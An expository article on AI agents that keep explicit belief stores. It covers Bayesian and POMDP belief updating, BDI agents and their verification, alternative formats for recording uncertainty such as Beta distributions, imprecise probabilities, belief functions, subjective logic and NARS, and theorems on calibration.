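# Agents with explicit, testable beliefs, and whether they can be proved correct

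## What is an agent with an explicit belief store?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Some agents keep a separate record, called a belief store, of what they take to be true about the world. Each entry in the store consists of a belief, its uncertainty and its source. The part of the agent that chooses actions consults the store but is separate software, so an engineer can read or change one without touching the other. Keeping a separate record also seems to make it possible to prove theorems about the agent, such as that it updates its beliefs properly or that it never picks an action it believes to be dangerous. The central question is which parts of such an agent people can prove correct, and on what assumptions.

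### The loop

Take an agent that orders parts from a supplier through an outside service, API X. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.) The agent cannot see inside API X. It assumes that the key that identifies it to the service is valid, that the network is up and that the service is up, and it keeps track of how often its calls succeed. It then goes round a loop of five steps:

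1. **Observe.** The agent sends a call at 14:02 and no reply comes back within ten seconds: a timeout.
2. **Compare with the store.** According to the store, API X is up and about 95% of calls succeed, so a timeout is unusual but far from impossible.
3. **Revise.** The agent lowers its confidence that the service and the network are both up.
4. **Choose an action or a test.** It could send the order again, wait, or send a harmless request to some unrelated site to find out whether the network works.
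5. **Record the outcome.** The agent writes down what it did, what came back and when.

Most rounds are duller than this one. The call succeeds, the observation agrees with the store, and step 3 changes almost nothing.

Accounts of such agents divide the loop into steps differently. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes a version in which a "belief revision function" combines new observations with existing beliefs and ensures that they do not conflict before the agent considers what it might do. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) does not distinguish between actions and tests in step 4, since in general every action both affects the world and provides information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and one that drives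 into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

### What one entry holds

Just before the failed call, the store of the ordering agent might look like this:

| Statement | Uncertainty | Provenance | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is valid | 99.5% | Supplier's email; no refusals so far | 3 March | Assumption |
| The network is up | 99% | Reply to the last call | Today, 13:20 | Assumption |
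| API X is up | 98% | Reply to the last call; supplier's status page | Today, 13:20 | Assumption |
| About 95% of calls succeed | A range around 95% | The count in the row below | Today, 13:20 | Assumption |
| 190 of the last 200 calls succeeded | None | The agent's own log | Today, 13:20 | Known fact |

The percentages in the first three rows are credences, which are the probabilities an agent gives to statements. The date matters because things can change afterward, so a reply at 13:20 is good evidence about 13:20 but weaker evidence about 14:02.

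Provenance covers where an entry came from and which other entries it depends on. The supplier's status page is testimony from a company that may be slow to admit an outage, whereas the log is the agent's own record. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says more generally that a first-hand observation warrants different treatment from an untrusted agent's claim. If the log turns out to count retries as separate calls, the agent can use the recorded dependencies to see that the 95% depends on the log.

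Real designs vary in what they put in these columns. In *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), provenance limits how firmly the agent may state a claim. The agent never flatly asserts a claim it inferred, however high the claim's confidence. The software assigns provenance based on how the claim arrived, rather than using a classifier to guess it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) presents Nous, a memory system that spreads probability over a short list of possible values. For a person's employer, it might hold 87% on one company, 8% on another and 5% on "unknown". Nous mainly stores changes to these beliefs, recording the entity and attribute, the probabilities before and after, the surprise in bits, a timestamp and the supporting text. Anyone can read the whole sequence of revisions to see why the agent holds its current belief.

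The last column separates assumptions from known facts. An assumption is an entry that the agent relies on but is ready to give up. A known fact is one that the agent protects from ordinary revision, such as a direct measurement or a proved statement. When the call fails at 14:02, the agent records "the call at 14:02 timed out" as a known fact, but not "API X is down", because it observed only the lack of a response, which has several possible causes. Designers cause problems when they let such inferences be recorded as known facts.

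An entry stored as knowledge can still be false, because a clock may be wrong or a log corrupt. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Knowledge and Acting*, warns that researchers use "knowledge" and "belief" more or less interchangeably, and that one module of an agent may treat as true something another module can revise. Labeling an entry as knowledge or belief therefore records a choice someone has made about how to treat it.

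### Hidden states and Bayes' rule

Whether API X is up is a hidden state, meaning that it affects what happens to the agent but the agent cannot observe it directly. The agent gets only a partial observation, such as a reply, a refusal or a timeout, that several hidden states could have produced. Kaelbling and colleagues give the standard mathematical model of this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states of the world, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation. The agent has two parts. A state estimator maintains the belief state, which is a probability for every possible state of the world, and a policy chooses actions based only on the belief state.

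The estimator works by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence by how likely it made the evidence. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. These results are the agent's posterior.

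We can ignore the key when explaining the timeout at 14:02, because a bad key produces a refusal, not a timeout. We assume that at most one thing is broken, and that a healthy connection times out 2% of the time and a broken one 90% of the time.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a timeout | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and API X both up | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0194 | 0.42 |
| API X down | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 0.39 |
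| Network down | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.19 |

One timeout lowers the agent's credence that all is well from 97% to 42%. A second lowers it to below 2%, if the two timeouts are independent given the state of the world. But API X remains exactly twice as likely as the network to be at fault, and more timeouts would not change that ratio, because both faults produce timeouts at the same rate. To tell the faults apart, the agent needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other, such as the result of the request to an unrelated site.

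The 2% and the 90% are part of the agent's model of the world. If they are wrong, the agent can do the arithmetic perfectly and still arrive at a bad belief.

The full update also allows for the world changing between observations. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new credence in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

where T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the sum runs over all the old states s. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, the other three look identical, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. A robot that starts out equally unsure among the three plain squares, steps east and does not see the goal should hold 10%, 45% and 45% for squares one, two and four. After another step east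 with no goal in sight, the figures are 10%, 16% and 74%. The robot has seen nothing but blank squares and yet has a fairly good idea of where it is.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing more about past actions and observations would help the agent know the present state. This holds if the agent's model of the world is complete and correct, in which case the agent has no need to record the provenance of its beliefs. But an agent whose model may be wrong has a reason to keep the history, because it may need to reinterpret the same evidence.

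### The contrast with a neural network

A neural network has no table like the one above. What a large language model "believes" about API X depends on its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and on its context, which is the text it is currently given. The same network both holds this information and produces the next output, so the beliefs are not cleanly separated from the part that chooses. Agiollo and Omicini call such models subsymbolic because they work on numbers, whereas a symbolic system manipulates symbols that a person can read.

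This makes revision awkward, because an engineer can delete a sentence from the context without removing what the weights contribute to the same belief. Many current agents surround a language model with notes and databases, which only partly helps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* observes that such an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and raises the question of how to revise beliefs when only some of them are explicit statements.

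### Where the design came from

One forerunner of such agents is the knowledge-based system, a program that uses stored information about some field to act or solve problems. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* divides such a system's memory into a knowledge base and a belief state. The knowledge base is long-term memory, built up through learning before the agent acts, and the belief state is short-term memory for the current situation. "Healthy connections rarely time out" belongs in the knowledge base, and "API X is up" belongs in the belief state. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, date work on revising such knowledge bases to the 1970s. They give much of the credit for the later theory to Allen Newell's idea of the "knowledge level", which describes a system by its knowledge and goals, regardless of how the machine stores them.

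The most ambitious early design was probably SEAN, a program described in Doyle's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980). SEAN would represent its own beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in a single language and reason about them as it reasoned about anything else. It would record each inference as a reason for the resulting belief, and hold the belief only while at least one reason for it was still valid. When it found two beliefs in conflict, it would trace their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and deliberate over which to drop. Doyle wanted intelligent machines to be able to change any fact or procedure they contained, including "built-in" ones. The record-keeping part of this design became a separate line of research called truth maintenance, in which one component draws inferences and another records them, as de Kleer (1986) describes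 in *An Assumption-Based TMS*.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents brought the separate belief store into working systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued for it using the example of air-traffic control. The wind keeps changing, and the system gets readings only from some aircraft at some places and times. It can't sense the whole wind field at once, so some component has to store its current information and update it with each new reading. They called that component the system's beliefs and said it could be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Their air-traffic system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft, and was being tested at Sydney airport on live radar data. Related software diagnosed faults on the space shuttle.

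To keep up with events, Rao and Georgeff's practical system stored only simple statements about the present, without "or" or "if". An agent with that store cannot write down "either the network or API X is down", which is what the ordering agent has most reason to believe after two timeouts. The belief state that Kaelbling and colleagues adopted from operations research can represent this easily, but their methods list every possible state of the world one by one. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no assumption, so three assumptions make eight states and thirty make more than a billion.

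### Why people want such agents

An explicit belief store is appealing partly because people can inspect it. When the ordering agent stops ordering, its operator can open the store, find that "API X is up" has dropped from 98% to 61%, and see which timeout lowered it. Rao and Georgeff gave this as a reason for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions in identifiable data structures. They said this helps when the system has to communicate with people or other software, and they expected it to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify.

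Errors are also easier to correct, at least when the fault lies in one entry. If the key has changed, the operator changes that row. Rao and Georgeff report that changing the tactics in an air-combat simulator took two months when the pilots' reasoning was written as FORTRAN rules, and less than a day once plans replaced the rules. The example is indirect because plans, which they regard as a special form of belief, are recipes for action rather than statements about the world. But the benefit comes from the same separation.

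An agent's explicit beliefs can also be used in proofs about its decisions. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking, which tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a program. They checked that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, whatever combination of inputs arrives. They did not try to show that nothing bad ever happens, which would require a model of the whole physical environment. Because the property they checked refers to the agent's beliefs, it can't be tested on a program without identifiable beliefs. The approach is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents for dangerous sites partly because a model checker can examine, in advance, the actual code that the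 agent will run.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Dennis and colleagues note that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects in the world. "The agent is correct" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

- **The code does what it should.** The program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The ordering agent's update really does compute Bayes' rule, say, and no entry ever loses its provenance.
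- **The beliefs match the world.** API X is up when the agent is sure that it is up, and where the agent is unsure, its percentages agree with how often such statements turn out to be true.
- **The actions are safe.** The agent does not cause the harms that its designers wanted to rule out, such as ordering the same parts twice.

The ordering agent could have any one of these without the others. If its code is flawless but its figure for how often healthy connections time out is wrong, it will calculate correctly and still hold false beliefs. It could also do damage while holding only true beliefs. Suppose the 14:02 order went through but the reply was lost. The agent correctly concludes that API X is up and sends the order again. Every entry in the store is true, but none covers whether the first order arrived, and the supplier ships two lots of parts. If the agent had wrongly believed that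 API X was down, it would have waited, and the only harm would have been a late delivery.

Dennis and colleagues show that the program chooses as it should given its beliefs, so their result belongs under the first heading. To show that its actions are safe, someone must also show that its beliefs about danger are accurate and that its actions have the effects it expects. Dennis and colleagues leave this to a separate analysis of the control system, the part that drives the motors and valves.

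## How should the agent record how sure it is?

The ordering agent's store held a single percentage for each assumption. That may not be enough, because a percentage doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has never been tossed, and the agent has seen another land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The agent may reasonably give heads a credence of 0.5 for both. But if each coin then lands heads once, the agent should raise its credence a good deal for the first coin and barely at all for the second. A service that the agent has never called is like the first coin, so it makes sense to send a few cheap trial calls before a large order. If the agent has already called a service 1,000 times, a few more calls will teach it almost nothing.

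A single credence records which way the evidence points but not how much evidence there is. Philosophers call these the balance and the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes Keynes, who observed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds weight.

### Eighteen successes in twenty calls

Go back to when the agent had called API X only twenty times, with eighteen successes. Assume that every call succeeds with the same unknown chance θ, independently of the others, and that the agent starts out thinking every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

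p(θ | data) = 3990 × θ¹⁸ × (1 − θ)²

This is a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so the agent only has to store two numbers. The mean, 19/22 or about 0.86, is its credence that the next call will succeed. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% credible interval from 0.70 to 0.97.

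A statistician who doesn't want a prior can compute the exact 95% confidence interval instead. Its lower end, 0.68, is the θ at which eighteen or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end, 0.99, is the θ at which eighteen or fewer would.

The 95% means something different for each interval. For the credible interval, it is the agent's probability that θ lies between 0.70 and 0.97, given its prior and these twenty calls. For the confidence interval, it means that, whatever θ is, if many agents each made twenty calls and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain θ. It does not follow that θ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.68 and 0.99 in this case. The guarantee also requires the agent to fix the number of calls in advance. An agent that checks its interval after every call needs a confidence sequence instead.

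The credible interval depends on the prior. If the agent had started from the supplier's figure of 95% and given it the weight of a hundred calls, the same data would have produced a mean of 0.94. Both intervals also depend on the assumption that calls are independent and have a constant chance of success. If outages come in runs, twenty calls contain less information than twenty independent calls would, and both intervals are probably too narrow.

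### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the full posterior already contains the missing information. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(501, 501) both have a mean of 0.5, but observing one head moves the first mean to 0.667 and the second to 0.5005. A one-off statement such as "the key is valid" has no underlying θ, but the agent's other probabilities determine how far its credence would fall if the key were refused. A credence based on weighty evidence moves less when new evidence comes in, a property the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls resiliency.

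This seems right about what the agent should record, as long as it keeps the whole distribution and not just the mean. But it doesn't explain where the prior should come from. Whether a prior treats all values as equally likely depends on which quantity is used. For example, a flat prior over how fast ice falls in clouds is not flat over how long the ice stays there, although the two quantities describe much the same thing.

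The reply also doesn't justify many people's preference for bets with known odds. In Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices if the person is maximizing expected winnings. This counts against the Bayesian only if those people are being reasonable, which is still in dispute.

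### Sets of probabilities

One alternative is to hold a set of probability functions instead of one, and to update each by Bayes' rule. The agent can then report the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to a statement. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does this for counts. It uses every Dirichlet prior (the Beta's generalization to more than two outcomes) of a fixed strength s. If an outcome has occurred a times in N trials, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, give the bounds on its probability next time as

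lower = a / (N + s), upper = (a + s) / (N + s)

With s = 2, eighteen successes in twenty calls give a range of 0.82 to 0.91. This is narrower than the credible interval because it covers how the probability of success on the next call varies with the prior. Before any calls the bounds are 0 and 1, and for the well-tested coin they are 0.499 and 0.501.

Piatti and colleagues proved a result that makes this model hard to use in a belief store. If there is any chance, however small, of misreading any outcome as any other, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 no matter how much data comes in. This is because the set includes priors under which every call almost certainly succeeds, and an agent with such a prior would attribute every recorded failure to misreading. In their example, with 35 observations and a 20% chance of misreading, the prediction climbs to 1 only in the last hundred-thousandth of the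 range of priors. Excluding those extreme priors would help, but someone would have to decide where to set the cutoff. The ordering agent faces this problem because it can log a failure when an order went through and only the reply was lost.

The width of the bounds is not a reliable measure of weight either. Two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about a coin can leave the bounds wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Bounds can also widen as evidence arrives, which is called dilation. In an example from Roger White, the agent knows nothing about a statement X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that the agent can't tell which side is heads. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" face up. The coin has therefore landed heads if X is true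 and tails if it is false, so each member of the set now gives heads the same probability as X. The agent's probability for heads was exactly 0.5 and now runs from 0 to 1.

Sets of probabilities also make decisions harder. Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, yet an agent that considers each bet separately may find no reason to accept either. Elga first argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could require an agent to accept at least one of the bets, but later acknowledged that some rules do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those rules lead to odd choices in other cases.

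### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory lets an agent put probability on a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. It assigns a mass m to each set, with the masses adding up to 1. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, define two quantities for a statement A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B inside A
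Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Belief (Bel) is usually taken as a lower bound on the probability of A, and plausibility (Pl) as an upper bound. After two timeouts, the ordering agent could put 0.9 on "the network or API X is down" and 0.1 on the full list of possibilities. "Something is down" then has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1, while "API X is down" has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

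To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses, gives each product to the overlap of the two sets, discards the products where the sets don't overlap, and scales up the rest:

m(A) = (1/K) × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summed over B ∩ C = A

where K is 1 minus the total discarded. Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample has two doctors. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor. They agree only on the tumor, with a product of 0.0001. K is also 0.0001, so the rule makes the tumor certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

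A defender of the rule can blame the inputs, since each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the favored diagnosis to "it could be any of these", the rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and 0.015 to the tumor. This result is much more sensible, but the rule still discards 98% of the mass, and its answer doesn't show the conflict. An agent that uses the rule should at least record K, because so much disagreement suggests that a source is broken or that the true answer is missing from the list. Philippe Smets's version of the theory leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, so the conflict stays visible.

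### Subjective logic

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, builds on belief functions. An "opinion" about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability to use in the absence of evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u. With r observations for the statement and s against,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

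where W controls how fast uncertainty shrinks. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the twenty calls give b = 0.82, d = 0.09 and u = 0.09. The expected probability is 0.86, the same as the mean of Beta(19, 3). This is no coincidence, because these settings amount to a flat prior, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. It applies opinions to measurements that either meet a safety threshold or don't. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) similarly treats the narrowness of the matching Beta distribution as "second-order confidence".

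Dezert and colleagues object that an opinion mostly renames old quantities. Jøsang concedes this for b, d and u, which contain the same information as the older pair of belief and plausibility. Combining opinions raises a more practical problem. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) points out that, with the logic's operators for adding, multiplying and dividing, the resulting uncertainty depends on the order of the operands. Two agents that combine the same opinions in different orders could therefore differ in how sure they are of the same conclusion.

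### Frequency and confidence in NARS

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is Pei Wang's design for a reasoner that never has enough knowledge or time. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives each statement a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w, c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, and k is a constant, normally 1. The twenty calls give f = 0.90 and c = 0.95. The value of c measures how stable f is, not the chance that the success rate is near 0.90. One more call can only move f to between 18/21 and 19/21. Wang notes that this range matches Walley's bounds when s equals k.

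If two bodies of evidence don't overlap, an agent can combine them by adding their counts. For example, nine black crows out of ten and three out of four make twelve out of fourteen. NARS does this, but when the evidence overlaps, it keeps the judgment with the higher confidence instead. So an agent needs to record where its evidence came from, because it can't add "18 of 20" to "190 of 200" if the twenty calls are among the two hundred.

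Wang argues against putting a probability on a probability, because the second would need a third and so on, and because a system always open to new evidence can't assume that a "true" frequency exists. As a result, the beliefs in NARS do not form one consistent probability distribution, as Wang accepts. Theorems about Bayesian agents therefore don't automatically apply to NARS. *PLN and NARS* (2024) compares NARS with a probabilistic logic called PLN. It finds that their inference rules diverge when PLN assigns higher confidence to the probabilities of its terms, and that PLN's conclusions then become strongly Bayesian.

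For plain counts, though, the choice of format matters less than these disputes suggest:

| Format | No evidence | 18 of 20 | 500 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta posterior: mean, 95% credible interval | 0.50, 0.03–0.98 | 0.86, 0.70–0.97 | 0.50, 0.47–0.53 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet bounds, s = 2 | 0–1 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.499–0.501 |
| Opinion (b, d, u), W = 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.002 |
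| NARS (f, c), k = 1 | undefined, 0 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.999 |

An engineer can compute every row from the numbers of successes and failures. The agent should probably store those counts, with a record of where they came from, and derive whichever format it needs. None of the rows shows whether the agent's confidence is calibrated, which depends on how its statements turn out.

### Why a known fact should seldom get probability 1

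The agent should not give even a known fact a probability of exactly 1. If P(H) = 1, the alternative to H has probability 0. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so the alternative stays at 0 and no evidence can lower P(H).

Suppose API X refuses 99% of calls with a bad key and 0.1% of calls with a good one, independently each time. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure its key is good drops to about 50% after one refusal and 0.1% after two. If it starts at 99.9999%, it takes three refusals to drop to 0.1%. An agent that starts at 100% will still be certain after a thousand refusals, and will have to explain them some other way. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley made an exception for logical truths. Wang likewise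 reserves c = 1 for definitions and mathematics, and Jøsang considers opinions with no uncertainty unnatural in practice.

A protected entry doesn't need probability 1. Protection is a rule about which entry to give up first, so the store can record it in the status column and still put 99.99% in the uncertainty column. The row for the 190 successful calls listed its uncertainty as "none", which slightly overstated how reliable the log is. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic also rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this.

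Bayes' rule has a trap of its own here, because an agent that updates on an observation E thereafter gives E probability 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more general rule lets the agent be unsure of what it observed. If its new credence in E is q, then

new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

In the earlier example, a timeout lowered the agent's credence that all was well from 97% to 42%. If the agent is only 95% sure that the call timed out, the rule gives 45% instead.

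### A hundred beliefs at 99%

An agent can be confident in each entry but much less confident that all of them are correct. If it holds a hundred independent beliefs at 0.99 each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Similarly, if it records a hundred independent 95% credible intervals, it should expect about five to miss their true values, and the probability that none does is about 0.6%.

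Correlation can push the figure either way. If the agent knows only P(A) and P(B), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two services each work 90% of the time, both work at once between 80% and 90% of the time, or 81% if they are independent. If an agent holds a hundred beliefs, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 when the beliefs are either all true or all false, perhaps because they come from one log. It is 0 when exactly one of them must be false and the agent has no idea which.

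Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox involves a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner. Suppose an agent accepts any statement with a probability above 0.99, along with whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the agent accepts that each one will lose, and hence that no ticket will win. This contradicts another statement it accepts, that one ticket will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold below 1 a big enough lottery produces the same contradiction. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the contradiction but leaves the agent with beliefs that no evidence can lower.

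David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) produces a similar contradiction without a lottery. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but knows from experience that long books contain mistakes, so the preface says that this one does too. The agent with a hundred independent beliefs is in a similar position, since it should be 63% sure that at least one of them is false. These beliefs are consistent when held as credences. The contradiction appears only when the author or the agent turns them into flat statements and reasons from all of them at once.

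An agent that plans with flat statements therefore has to give something up. It could accept no statements and calculate with credences throughout, but this quickly takes a lot of computation. Kyburg's answer was to accept each statement without automatically accepting their conjunction. A designer can apply this by checking the combined risk whenever a plan relies on several assumptions. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, even if they are correlated. Just before the failed call, the ordering agent's credences in its key, the network and API X were 99.5%, 99% and 98%, so the chance that at least one was false was at most 3.5%. For a hundred assumptions at 99%, the sum is 100%, so the agent needs either much higher credences or a plan that relies on fewer assumptions.

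## When is the recorded confidence calibrated?

An agent's credences are calibrated if about 80% of the statements it holds at 80% are true, and likewise at every other level. The matching idea for intervals is coverage, which is right if about 95% of the agent's 95% intervals contain the true value. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. The agent can pool its 80% statements about keys, networks and suppliers, and none of them needs a "true" probability of its own.

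### Measuring calibration

Suppose the ordering agent predicted, for each of its last fifty orders, whether the parts would arrive by Friday, and always used one of three figures. Sorting the predictions by figure gives a reliability table:

| Stated credence | Orders | Arrived by Friday | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 10 points |

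The agent looks overconfident in the lower two rows, but this could be bad luck. If its 95% predictions were calibrated and independent, 17 or fewer out of 20 would still come true about 8% of the time.

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each row, which here is 0.08. Forecasters who use many different figures have to group them into bins first, and the result depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score avoids this. It is the average squared difference between each forecast p and its outcome y, where y is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if not:

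B = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual credence. The agent scores 0.191. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap, here 0.008. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within each row, here 0.183. It is low when the cases in each group mostly have the same outcome. Since 37 of the 50 orders arrived on time, an agent that forecast 74% for every order would have scored 0.192. The ordering agent did barely better, because its overconfidence canceled most of what it gained by separating orders that were more likely to arrive on time from those that were less likely to.

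### Calibration is not knowledge

Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Here are three ways to forecast its weather:

| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% on odd days, 0% on even days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on odd days, 25% on even days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

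The third forecaster is miscalibrated but much more useful than the first, whose forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the long run but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

One remedy is to check calibration separately on subsets of days. In the alternating climate, the 50% forecast fails when checked on odd days alone. But *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows that a few such checks are not enough. If the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days, the 50% forecast passes on odd days and on even days, even though it always rains after two dry days. For the ordering agent, a sensible subset to check is the calls it makes just after a failure.

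### Three theorems

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated. "Coherent" means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, including when it updates on evidence. Suppose it makes forecasts one at a time, learning each outcome before making the next, and we check a subset of them. We can choose the subset by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew before each outcome. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between its average forecast and the share of events that happen shrinking to zero as the subset grows. This is because it expects each forecast error to average zero given everything that came before, so the errors should cancel out.

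A coherent forecaster can still be miscalibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane observes that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd day and on no even day is coherent. Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster's expectation of being calibrated comes true, under some technical conditions, if one of the forecaster's hypotheses describes the world correctly and the prior doesn't rule it out. So a builder who has proved that the store computes Bayes' rule still needs this assumption to conclude that the store's credences are calibrated.

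The theorem also implies that a coherent agent can't learn from evidence that it is miscalibrated. It gives long-run miscalibration a probability of 0, which breaks Cromwell's rule. Suppose that, over several years, 80% of daily temperatures have come out above the agent's median forecast. According to its own probabilities, each day was an independent fifty-fifty event, so this record has no bearing on tomorrow. Dawid thought this inability to learn was less troubling for a constructed system than for a person, because people use such a system tentatively and change it when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that such changes are incoherent and might not improve the results. A builder should probably put the calibration check outside the Bayesian update and have the agent log every outcome. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) explains that without feedback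 on outcomes, even a coherent forecaster does not always expect to be calibrated.

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. For any given prior, his proof makes the weather depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 50%, it rains with probability x + 50%, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. The construction works against any deterministic forecaster, since anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can work out the next forecast in advance.

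An agent's predictions may affect the service they are about, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If many copies of the ordering agent send their bulk orders whenever they predict that API X can handle them, the extra load could make it fail. So a builder can't prove that a deterministic update rule is calibrated without assuming something about the world.

Foster and Vohra got around this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by letting the forecaster randomize. The forecaster computes a probability distribution over forecasts and draws one from it. Its opponent, called Nature, may know the method and all past draws but must choose the outcome without seeing the current draw. Their 2011 survey gives a short proof. Suppose the forecaster may use only the figures 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and Nature announces its strategy first. The forecaster can then compute the probability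 of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed figure, which keeps its expected calibration score small over a long enough run. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, going first is no disadvantage in a game like this if both sides may randomize. So the forecaster has a strategy that keeps the expected score just as small without the announcement, whatever Nature does.

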